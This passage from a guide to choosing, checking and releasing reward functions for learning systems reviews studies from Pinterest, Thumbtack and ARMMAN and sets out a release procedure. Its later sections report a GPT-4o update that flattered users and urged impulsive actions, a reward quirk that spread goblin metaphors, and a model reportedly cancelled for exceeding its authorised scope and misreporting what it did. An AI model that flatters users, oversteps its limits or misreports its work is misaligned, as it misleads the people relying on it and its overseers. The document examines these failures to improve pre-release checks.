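4. Repeat step 3 with 25 values of α, and estimate the results of each on records from 7 other days.
5. Drop every policy that another one matches or beats on both outcomes, and plot the rest.

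The reward formula in step 3 has an adjustable weight, α, and each value of α gives a different candidate reward. Suppose one setting gives a 10% chance of a save and a 30% chance of a view, while another gives 14% and 22%. At α = 0.2 they score 0.140 and 0.156, so the system picks the second. At α = 0.5 they score 0.20 and 0.18, so it picks the first. Because the model predicts saves and views separately, staff can switch to another candidate reward by changing α, without retraining.

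Step 4 uses the self-normalised estimator described earlier, and only about one request in 49 matches a policy's choice. The model counts a request with 200 saves the same as a request with one save, which reduces noise but hides any effect on heavy savers.

Varying α can miss balanced options. Suppose one policy adds 10 saves and no views, another adds 10 views and no saves, and a third adds 4 of each. Neither of the others beats the third on both outcomes, so it belongs on the frontier. But whatever the value of α, the third scores 4 and one of the others scores at least 5. A team with a handful of fixed candidates is therefore better off plotting all of them than relying on a weighted sum to find the good ones. A single α also can't cover three or more goals, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

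### Pinterest's predictions and live results

Zhou and colleagues chose three policies from the chart for live tests: one that favoured saves, one that favoured views and one in between. Each ran on 1% of home-feed traffic for two weeks. The researchers had planned to test only policies with no predicted loss on either outcome, but the policy that favoured saves was predicted to reduce views by 0.30%.

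| Policy | Saves, predicted | Saves, live | Views, predicted | Views, live | Successful sessions, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves (α = 0.17) | +2.77% | +2.26% | −0.30% | −0.21% | −0.09% |
| Balanced (α = 0.21) | +1.46% | +1.35% | +0.41% | −0.04% | −0.02% |
| Favours views (α = 0.24) | +0.31% | +0.66% | +1.18% | +0.30% | +0.13% |

The correlation between predicted and live changes was 0.999 for saves and 0.986 for views, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that the chart is a reliable basis for choosing a policy. However, each correlation comes from only three points. Three pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would have a correlation of at least 0.986 about 5% of the time. The test was also easy, because raising α is meant to trade saves for views, and any forecast that got this direction right would have a high correlation.

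Correlation also ignores the size of the changes. A predicted 1.18% rise in views turned out to be 0.30%, and the balanced policy's predicted 0.41% rise became a tiny fall.

More seriously, the summary left out successful sessions, those with at least one key positive action, because the team had no offline prediction for them. Pinterest treats these sessions as a core measure. They rose 0.13% under the third policy, an increase the paper describes as significant. That policy had the smallest predicted gain in saves, so reviewers who wanted more saves would have passed over it.

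#### Results by group

In a second set of tests, α could differ between three groups of users. Frequent savers had saved something on at least 4 of the last 28 days. Casual users had been active on at least 4 of those days but had saved on fewer than 4. The third group was everyone else, who were the least active users.

| Policy | Frequent savers, predicted | Live | Casual users, predicted | Live | Least active, predicted | Live |
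|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours saves | +0.02% | −0.09% | +10.34% | +7.62% | +4.87% | +1.70% |
| Balanced | +0.02% | +0.36% | +5.04% | +3.36% | +3.12% | −1.42% |
| Favours views | +0.02% | −0.11% | +2.36% | +1.90% | +0.70% | −2.44% |

The predictions for casual users were good. For the least active users, two of the three predictions had the wrong sign, despite a correlation of 0.929. Reviewers who chose the balanced policy would have expected this group to save 3.12% more, but it saved 1.42% less.

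The frequent savers' results give some idea of how much of this could be chance. Only one value of α had no predicted loss for them, so they got the same policy in all three tests, yet their results ranged from −0.11% to +0.36%. The least active users save far fewer images, so their figures should be noisier, and a 1.42% fall on its own is weak evidence of harm. The 2.44% fall under the third policy makes chance a less convincing explanation. However, all the tests shared one comparison group, so if that group was unusual by chance, every result would be affected.

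The errors in the predictions for views were more regular. For the two less active groups, all six live gains were between 20% and 31% of the predicted gains, so reviewers of the next chart could divide predicted gains in views by about four. This wouldn't work for frequent savers, whose views were predicted to rise by 0.75% but fell by 0.20% to 0.33% in the three tests.

Reviewers should also check that the group results fit the total. Zhou and colleagues report that saves among all users fell by 2.19% under the policy that favoured views. This figure has to be an average of the changes in each group, weighted by the group's share of saves. For it to be correct, the least active users would have to make about nine-tenths of all saves, but the other two rows imply that they make about an eighth. With the weights from those rows, the fall would be roughly 0.2%, so the published figure may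 have a misplaced decimal point.

Pinterest also tested a simpler option, giving everyone the average of the weights that the personalised system had been choosing. Saves fell by 0.24% and views rose by 0.07%, whereas the personalised system raised them by 0.12% and 0.21%. Reviewers can use this comparison to judge whether personalisation is worth having, as they can with the best single message in the booking app's table.

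### Choosing with the help of a score

A chart with two outcomes is fairly easy to read, but reviewers of a robot or a game agent may have only some code and a set of clips. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, introduced earlier, expresses how well a reward agrees with a person's ranking as a single number. Two small studies tested whether it helps practitioners choose a reward function.

In the first study, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water world. For every choice, participants could see the two reward functions, watch 12 clips and see an expert's ranking of the clips. For some choices they had nothing else. For others they also had each reward's coefficient, or the coefficient and a plot showing where the reward's ranking differed from the expert's. A choice was correct if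 agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the task.

| What participants saw | Correct choices | Mental workload (1 to 7) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 | 661 seconds |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 | 334 seconds |
| Rewards, coefficient and plot | 95% | 1.83 | 393 seconds |

Without the coefficient, over half the participants did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The improvements in correct choices and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude the work of ranking the clips.

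The test favoured the coefficient in two ways. The "expert" ranking came from the task's own score, which also determined the correct choice, so the coefficient contained information about the answer. The pairs were also very unequal. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse reward had an average final score below 2, while those trained on the better one scored about 30 to 52. Reviewers choosing among candidates that have passed several checks will face much smaller differences.

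Most participants (73%) preferred having the plot as well as the coefficient. One explained that the plot showed exactly which clips the reward had ranked differently. Two liked the coefficient alone least, because it seemed too aggregated to explain anything. The plot didn't make participants' choices much more accurate, but a reviewer who has to defend a decision to colleagues needs to know which behaviours the reward gets wrong.

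The second study used a harder task. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game. One of the researchers acted as the expert and gave preferences on pairs of clips. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip in 15 of these pairs. Six participants, chosen at random, also saw the coefficient update after every change.

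Agents trained on the final rewards from the group that saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the group that didn't see it. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042, one-sided test). Participants who saw the coefficient also reported about 30% less mental workload.

The standard error for the group of five was 0.20, the same as its average. Because success rates must fall between 0 and 1, this can happen only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. If one more person's reward had succeeded, the average would have doubled to about 0.40. The result is encouraging, but it depends on very few people.

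Even with the coefficient, participants still adjusted the weights an average of 44 times, compared with 50 times without it. When a program fitted a reward to all 148 of the expert's preferences, that reward led to a landing rate of 70%, about as good as the tuned rewards. The game's built-in reward led to 100%. For a task like this, reviewers might do better to spend their time judging clips and let a program find the weights.

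### When a language model reads the summary

Some systems give the outcome summary to a language model instead of a person. *A Decision-Language Model (DLM) for Dynamic Restless Multi-Armed Bandit Tasks* (Behari, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes one developed with ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Health workers can phone only a small share of the women to encourage them to keep listening, so an agent decides whom to call. Its usual reward gives 1 point for each woman who is listening. A different reward could give extra points for women in a particular group.

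A member of staff types a request, such as "favour older mothers". A language model writes two reward functions, and the system trains a policy on each in a simulator. For each policy, the system reports what share of total listening came from each age band, income level and so on. The language model reads these reports and chooses the reward function that best fits the request. The chosen function serves as an example for a second round.

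Behari and colleagues tested 16 requests in a simulator built from the records of 7,668 mothers. They wrote an intended reward for each request and scored the results on a scale where 0 matched calling women at random and 1 matched a policy trained on the intended reward. The usual reward averaged 0.57. Rewards that the language model wrote without seeing any outcomes averaged 0.87, and those it chose after reading the reports averaged 0.93.

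The reports couldn't help when the request was unclear. One request was to favour "technically challenged" mothers, by which the researchers meant women who relied on a husband's or relative's phone. In their published example, the language model's first reward also favoured women who couldn't read or who wanted evening calls. After the model read the outcomes, its next reward favoured women who used a husband's phone and also had links to certain health organisations, which was no closer to what the researchers meant. Simulated results can show who benefits from a reward, but only the person who made the request can say whether those are the right people. Behari and colleagues, who tested their system only in simulation, say health experts should monitor the results by group before anyone uses such a system.

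Shares can also mislead the reader, whether a person or a language model. Suppose 100 women are listening, 20 of them older. If a new policy keeps those 20 but loses 20 of the others, the older women's share rises from 20% to 25%, although none of them is better off. The summary should give the number of women listening in each group as well as the shares.

### Settling a trade-off with a written rule

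Requests often favour more than one group. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) tested a slightly modified version of ARMMAN's system on such requests, such as favouring both older women and women with little education. Sometimes the language model chose a reward that helped one group far more than the other. In other cases, it chose one that was worse for both groups than another candidate. A request to favour low-income women also reduced listening among highly educated women, whom the request hadn't mentioned.

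Verma and colleagues argue that an explicit rule should make the final choice. The language model still writes the candidates, 20 in their tests. The system then gives each reward a score sᵢ for each part i of the request, based on how much the policy trained on it improves results for that group. A social welfare function, a rule for combining benefits to different people, turns these scores into one number. They tested three:

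- The utilitarian rule picks the reward with the highest sum, Σ sᵢ.
- The egalitarian rule picks the reward whose lowest score is highest, max min sᵢ.
- The Nash rule picks the reward with the highest product, Π sᵢ.

Suppose three rewards lead to these invented gains in listening.

| Reward | Low-income women | Older women | Sum | Lowest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +30% | +2% | **32** | 2 | 60 |
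| B | +12% | +11% | 23 | **11** | 132 |
| C | +20% | +8% | 28 | 8 | **160** |

The utilitarian rule picks A, because the large gain for low-income women makes up for the small one for older women. The egalitarian rule picks B, because its worse-off group gains 11%. The Nash rule picks C. The rules differ on how much one group's gain can make up for another's smaller gain, so none of these choices is a mistake. The table lets reviewers see what they would give up with each one.

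The choice of units can also change which option is best under a given rule. Suppose low-income women currently hear 1,000 messages a week and older women hear 3,000, and no woman is in both groups. Counted in messages, A adds 300 + 60 = 360, B adds 120 + 330 = 450 and C adds 200 + 240 = 440. B is now best under the utilitarian rule, and C is best under the egalitarian rule because its lowest gain, 200, is the highest. Only the Nash result stays the same, because multiplying one group's scores by a constant changes every product by the same factor. A team should therefore settle on the rule and the units before it sees the scores, as with guardrail limits.

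The Nash rule works only with positive scores. A reward that harmed both groups, with changes of −20% and −10%, would have a product of 200, higher than any in the table. The team should use guardrails to remove harmful candidates before applying the rule.

Verma and colleagues compared the two systems on simulated groups of 2,100 women, with 210 calls a week for 12 weeks. Gains for the favoured groups totalled 13.1% with the written utilitarian rule and 6.8% when the language model chose. They then also asked for the distribution of benefits across other characteristics to stay unchanged. The language model's choices shifted that distribution almost as much as before, and the favoured groups no longer gained. With the written rule, the favoured groups gained 15.4% and the unintended shift fell by about two-thirds.

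The records contained too few calls to show what a call achieves, so the researchers generated those effects artificially. The results are therefore better evidence about the two ways of choosing than about how much the women would benefit. Verma and colleagues also prove that if every score is within about 10% of its true value, the selected reward's welfare is at most 19% below that of the best candidate. This guarantee takes the rule as given, so it doesn't help a team that has chosen the wrong rule.

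### Clips of disagreements

Two policies can behave identically most of the time, so reviewers who watch random clips of each may see no difference, or may notice one that has nothing to do with the reward. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) propose showing the moments when the policies disagree.

One program runs the first agent in a simulator and checks at every step what the second would do. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent take over for several steps, records the result, then returns to the point of disagreement and continues with the first. It then repeats the process with the roles reversed. It ranks the disagreements by the difference in value between the agents' final positions. If one car overtakes on the left and another on the right, but both end up in similar positions, the disagreement ranks low. Reviewers see the top five disagreements,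 with both agents on the screen together.

Amitai and Amir first tested these clips with 74 people recruited online. Participants compared three agents, two at a time, that played Frogger, a game in which a frog must cross a road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. Some participants saw the disagreement clips, and others saw separate clips of the moments each agent rated most important. For all three pairs, significantly more people identified the better player from the disagreement clips. Several people who saw the separate clips thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs.

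A second test is closer to choosing a reward. Three agents drove on a simulated highway, each trained on a different reward: one for speed and a clear lane ahead, one for keeping away from nearby cars, and one for speed and staying in the right-hand lane. The researchers asked 45 people which agent showed more of a given trait. In one of the two comparisons, people did significantly better with disagreement clips, mostly because the separate clips of one agent happened to show it only in the right-hand lane. In the other, they did somewhat worse on one question, though not significantly. The clips for that question happened to show an empty lane, where the agent rewarded for speed and a clear lane could drive fast without appearing to keep its distance. With only five clips, chance details like these can determine what reviewers conclude.

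Participants were no more confident with the disagreement clips in either test, even where they were right more often. A team shouldn't judge a summary by how confident reviewers feel.

The ranking also depends on how the two agents value their final positions. Each agent learned those values from its own reward, so a flawed reward affects which of its consequences reviewers see. A team could instead rank the clips by a guardrail outcome, such as the distance to the nearest car. A fault that both policies share won't make their actions differ, so reviewers also need some ordinary clips.

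The team can do this for the booking app without a simulator, by taking users from the log for whom P and Q would choose different messages and showing both messages side by side. It should also report how often the policies differ, because ten striking examples don't show whether the policies disagree about half of all users or 1%.

### Who sits on the review

Before a rule can weigh benefits, someone has to decide what counts as a benefit. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) describes a method for decisions that affect several parties. Each party rates every combination of action and outcome from 0 to 1. A model predicts how likely each outcome is, and the party's expected rating for an action is the average of its ratings, weighted by those probabilities. A welfare rule or another compromise rule then selects the action. The method picks individual actions, but a review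 panel could rate the predicted outcomes of whole policies the same way. In the booking app, the parties would include customers, the plumbers and electricians who take the jobs, and the company.

The method assumes that people rate honestly. Suppose customers' true ratings of two policies are 0.8 and 0.7, and tradespeople's are 0.6 and 0.9. The egalitarian rule picks the second policy, because its lowest rating is 0.7. If customers claim to rate the second policy at only 0.3, the rule picks the first, which they prefer. The shared scale is also a problem, because a customer who finds a message slightly annoying and a plumber who might lose half a month's work can both give a policy 0, and the rule will treat their objections as equal.

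Vineis and colleagues also discuss "participation washing", in which an organisation consults people but gives them no real influence. For example, a company could gather views from hundreds of plumbers but leave the decision to the staff who chose the questions. Researchers they cite want affected people to have a say at the start and a continuing role in monitoring and auditing the system.

A small team can't represent everyone, but its panel can include people who didn't build the candidates. For the booking app, a sensible panel would include the person responsible for bookings, an analyst who can explain how reliable each estimate is, someone from customer support, and a tradesperson who gets work through the app. Support staff hear from people about to leave the app, and a tradesperson would notice if a reward brought in many requests for quotes that never became jobs.

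Someone on the panel should also be able to block a candidate because of its behaviour, even if every number looks good. OpenAI released a GPT-4o update despite expert testers' doubts, which shows why asking for such opinions isn't enough. Each reviewer can write down a choice and the reasons for it before the group discussion, so that one person's doubt reaches whoever makes the final decision.

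## Deciding whether to release

The decision-maker can release the chosen policy to everyone, test it on a few users, or send the reward function back for revision. Releasing it immediately would save weeks of work, so checking first is justified only if the benefits outweigh the delay.

A learning agent amplifies errors in its reward. In the example with three messages, choosing at random sent the joke to a third of users, while an agent rewarded for opens sends it to everyone. Even a slight bias in the reward can be amplified. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its chatbots' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, that reward tended to score answers containing either word above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's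 output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of its output.

Harm can also occur before evidence of it appears. Bookings, for example, take 30 days to count, although opt-outs show up within hours.

The last premise is that returning to the old policy doesn't undo everything. A user who has switched off notifications won't see the better messages that follow. A reward's effects can also outlast the reward. Mentions of goblins spread to responses outside the Nerdy personality, partly because OpenAI reused its models' answers as training data. The company removed the faulty reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and staff had to add an instruction to suppress the habit. Mentioning goblins is harmless, but a harmful habit could spread the same way.

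Checking before release is easy to defend when all three premises hold. If a mistake would show up within a day and do no lasting damage, the team can reasonably skip most of the checks and run a small live test.

### What checking costs

Suppose the booking app's team has a new reward with a 20% chance of being harmful. (The figures here are invented.) A good reward earns an extra £5,000 a week. A harmful one loses £20,000 a week for the six weeks the team takes to notice, plus £80,000 from users who switch off notifications for good, for a total of £200,000. The offline checks take two weeks and £6,000 of staff time. They catch 70% of harmful rewards but also reject 10% of good ones. Replacing a rejected good reward takes another 20 weeks, which costs £100,000 in lost gains.

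| Expected cost | Release at once | Check first |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a bad reward | 0.2 × £200,000 = £40,000 | 0.2 × 0.3 × £200,000 = £12,000 |
| Staff time | £0 | £6,000 |
| Delaying a good reward by two weeks | £0 | 0.8 × £10,000 = £8,000 |
| Rejecting a good reward | £0 | 0.8 × 0.1 × £100,000 = £8,000 |
| Total | £40,000 | £34,000 |

Checking first saves just £6,000. With the other figures unchanged, it's cheaper only when the chance of a harmful reward is above about 16%. It's cheaper here because of the £80,000 of lasting damage. Without that damage, releasing at once would cost £24,000 and checking first £29,200.

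Rejecting good reward functions costs more than the staff time, so stricter checks aren't always better. This supports the earlier rule of stopping only on a clearly bad result. The sum also lets extra bookings offset any kind of harm. A team that would never accept false safety warnings should keep them out of the calculation and treat them as a reason to reject the reward function.

### The GPT-4o update

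OpenAI ran many checks on its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, got a warning and released the update anyway. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI usually tested many small changes separately, then combined them into one updated model. This update included changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI reports that each change looked beneficial on its own, but believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

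In an invented example, a user asks about putting all their savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Two new signals each score the candid answer 0.4 and the flattering one 0.9.

| Signals in the reward | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Primary 80%, one new signal 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
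| Primary 60%, two new signals 20% each | 0.64 | 0.72 |

Adding either signal alone leaves the candid answer ahead, so separate tests would approve both. Adding both reverses the order.

OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The reward may not have been the only cause. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message (standing instructions to the model) that had unintended effects.

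Before the launch, the company checked the model with fixed test sets, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions with expert testers and a small A/B test. Results on the test sets generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged flattery. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but no test in the release process measured it.

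OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the good numbers, and it launched, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) suggests this happened because researchers are used to improving measured scores, and a company with perhaps hundreds of them can easily come to believe that they cover everything.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The new model's responses flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system message to reduce it. On Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

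OpenAI then promised several changes:

- Treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.
- Add tests for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) to the release process.
- Give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- Improve the offline tests and A/B tests.
- Announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

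### Which check could have caught it

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding the fault because it measured, among other things, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that was also part of the reward. A model trained to earn thumbs-ups should do well on that test whether or not its advice is good.

A longer test of user satisfaction might not have helped either. In *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on chatbot flattery, Jason Lee (2026) describes a Stanford experiment with 2,405 people. Those who talked to a flattering AI became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise. On one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. But they also trusted the flattering AI more and wanted to use it again. In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but this experiment suggests that rewarding satisfaction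 can encourage flattery over any period.

The most direct remedy would have been a guardrail against sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it, but the company hadn't measured it before release. OpenAI could have tested the model on a few hundred prompts about risky plans or family quarrels and limited how often it could side with a user who was clearly wrong. This test would probably have revealed the change.

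The team could have found the fault even earlier by comparing the reward with people's rankings. They would need to test the complete reward, including every new signal, on candid and flattering answers to the same questions. In the invented example, computing the third row reveals the reversal. The people ranking the answers should not be the users who asked the questions. Lambert quotes the researcher John Schulman, who suggests that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

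An exposure audit would have measured how often the starting model flattered users and how often the reward favoured flattery. The action-level check would have been harder to use, because it requires a target outcome, and OpenAI describes no measure of whether advice left people better off.

This is easier to see in hindsight, because a team that doesn't know which fault to look for could write hundreds of test prompts and miss it. But OpenAI's staff already knew about sycophancy, and their testers had noticed that something was wrong. In a day, they might have been able to measure the problem by comparing the old and new models' answers to the same personal questions.

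### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company began scoring answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, a drop of 64%. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

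The offline and live results agree well, although one is an average score and the other a frequency. But OpenAI had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, so improvement on a similar score was likely. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, argues that training against visible flattery may eventually teach models to flatter less obviously. A team that adds a guardrail to the reward should keep a separate measure of the same behaviour for testing, preferably people's judgements.

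OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes test sets that the company added later in 2025, including one for emotional reliance. The company was already studying that problem at the time of the GPT-4o update but had not made it part of the release process. Faults in a reward could still get through, as happened with the goblins. Staff first investigated the goblins in November 2025, when "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT after the launch of GPT-5.1, but did not find the level alarming. They connected the habit to the Nerdy personality only after GPT-5.4, though the investigation gave the company new tools for tracing behaviour to its cause.

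By September 2026 OpenAI had gone further, with an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, as described in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The same month, the company cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

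The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will now block a launch because of a model's behaviour. It's weaker evidence that OpenAI will keep its harder promise, to block a launch when the numbers look good and only the testers are uneasy, because this time the evaluations gave bad results.

### Thumbtack's later deployment

Thumbtack is one of the few companies to publish what happened after an offline check of a reward. After its checks showed that the same-day reward was backwards, the team froze its analysis and deployed the reward it had chosen in a new live test. The agent chose among five push messages, and 10% of its choices were random, which gave the team fair data for comparing rewards.

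Lee and colleagues report that their predictions held, including the effect of the session signal described earlier. A one-day reward would have promoted, with high confidence, messages that ranked in the middle or near the bottom on conversions after 25 days. In the one group of users for whom the messages clearly differed, the trained policy beat random assignment by 43%.

The result for the one-day reward is weaker than it sounds. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the five messages were nearly tied on conversions, which makes their order unreliable. If they were exactly tied, any given message would rank third or lower 60% of the time by chance. The evidence for the 43% gain is stronger. Its z-score is 3.11, and a result that extreme would occur about 0.2% of the time if the policy were no better than random choice. But it's an exploratory result from one group, and a team that looks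 at enough groups will find some large differences by chance. It also compares the policy only with random choice, so it doesn't show that another reward would have done worse.

The overall business result was null, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the messages being similar. That suggests checking, before any work on rewards, whether the best and worst messages differ much for any large group of users. If they don't, the team should write better messages first.

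The team did not run the experiment that would show whether the chosen reward increases conversions. Lee and colleagues call it the natural next experiment. It would randomly assign users to one of two agents, identical except that one learns from the chosen reward and the other from the old same-day signal. Each agent would have to learn only from its own users. If conversions were higher in the first group, the reward would be the only systematic explanation. The experiment would also need messages that really differ, or it would probably produce another null result.

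### Objections to checking offline

*Offline predictions are often wrong.* Agents can be compared offline using the randomised logs described earlier, but not using logs from a system that never varies its choices. *Designing for the Next Click* (2026), which describes an agent that reorders the rows of products on a shopping page, overstates the problem when it calls offline comparison of such agents "inherently infeasible". *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) proposes using data from ordinary A/B tests to predict whether a policy that keeps learning would do better than the fixed design.

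Estimates from good logs can still be wrong. Two of Pinterest's predictions for its least active users had the wrong sign. A team can tolerate such errors if it uses predictions mainly to reject candidate rewards. To reject a reward that favours the worst message, the team only needs to predict the direction of the effect correctly. It usually shouldn't choose one candidate over another because their forecasts are +3% and +2%.

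*Live tests are better.* For a single candidate, the invented costs support this objection. Testing the new reward on 5% of users for six weeks would cost £2,000 in expected harm and £22,800 in delayed gains. If the test always reaches the right verdict, this total of £24,800 is lower than the cost of releasing at once or relying on offline checks. Doing the full two weeks of checks before the test would raise the total to about £43,000. With one candidate and modest, repairable harm, a team should do only the checks that take an afternoon and then run a small test.

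Offline checks become more worthwhile as the number of candidates grows. In the earlier example, enrolling two groups took 30 days, so each extra candidate adds 15 days. Testing four candidates together would take 45 days longer than testing one, while offline checks would take two weeks and might eliminate three of the four.

A live test also can't reveal problems that its measures don't cover. *Designing for the Next Click* reports an A/B test of almost two weeks in which the agent beat a fixed layout. Both the agent's reward and the test's main measure were based mainly on clicks. A harmful proxy would be more likely to show in purchases, which the researchers recorded as a secondary measure. Participants still suffer any harm the test uncovers, which matters more for health advice than for the order of a shopping page.

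*Passing the checks can create false confidence.* In the cost example, 78% of rewards would pass, and about 1 in 13 of those would still be harmful. If the team relaxes after a pass and takes twelve weeks instead of six to notice the harm, the expected cost of checking first rises from £34,000 to £41,200. The team would then do better to skip the checks and watch closely.

This objection seems the most serious, because the danger grows as the checks become more impressive. A team can treat a pass only as permission for a live test, and can also write beside each pass what that check couldn't have detected. For instance, an off-policy estimate might carry the note "does not cover users tiring of messages".

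### A release procedure

As an example of a release, suppose the booking app's panel has chosen candidate Q from the previous section. The team predicts that Q will raise bookings from 10 to 11 per 1,000 users over 30 days and leave opt-outs at 3, below the limit of 4.

1. **Fix the stop conditions.** Before the test, write down the numbers that would pause it and who will pause it. Opt-outs can only accumulate, so the team can stop as soon as they clearly pass 4 per 1,000 users, without waiting 30 days. If 120 of the first 20,000 users opt out, the rate is 6 per 1,000 with a 95% interval of 4.9 to 7.1, and the test should stop.

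2. **Give someone the authority to block on qualitative evidence.** This person should not be responsible for bookings. A support worker's report that messages are frightening people is enough to pause the release while the team investigates. Anyone who overrules a block should have to give written reasons.

3. **Run a small live test with a minimum length.** Detecting a rise from 10 to 11 bookings takes about 163,000 users in each of two groups, for an 80% chance of success. At 10,000 users a day in each group, enrolment takes 17 days, and the last users need another 30. The team shouldn't declare success before day 47, however good the early figures look. Checking for harm every day is sensible, since a false alarm costs only a pause, but stopping at the first good result would often mean acting on luck. If the agent learns during the test, the team should also decide beforehand how long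 it gets to learn before its results count.

4. **Expand in stages and keep monitoring.** After a successful test, move to 25% of users, then to most of the rest. Leave a random 5% on the old policy so that the team can tell a bad reward from a quiet season. Track each guardrail by user group, and have someone read a sample of messages every week. Keeping a small share of message choices random also supplies the log for the next comparison of rewards.

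5. **Keep a working fallback.** The old policy should be running and ready to take over, and the team should practise the switch. After a rollback, it should also keep the withdrawn policy's outputs out of future training data until someone has inspected them, or the fault may return as the goblins did.

6. **Write a record.** It should contain the exact reward formula and weights, the training settings, every prediction with its margin of error, the candidates rejected and why, the reviewers' individual opinions, and the name of whoever decided. When the results come in, the team adds them beside the predictions. After several releases it can see which predictions tend to be too high, and whose doubts tend to be right.

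7. **List the events that reopen the choice.** Any change to the reward's signals or weights should do so, even a small one, and the team should test the combined reward as well as each change. So should a new learning algorithm, a new kind of message, a large shift in who uses the app, or a guardrail that drifts towards its limit. The team should repeat the action-level check every few months, since a proxy that once ranked the messages correctly can stop doing so.
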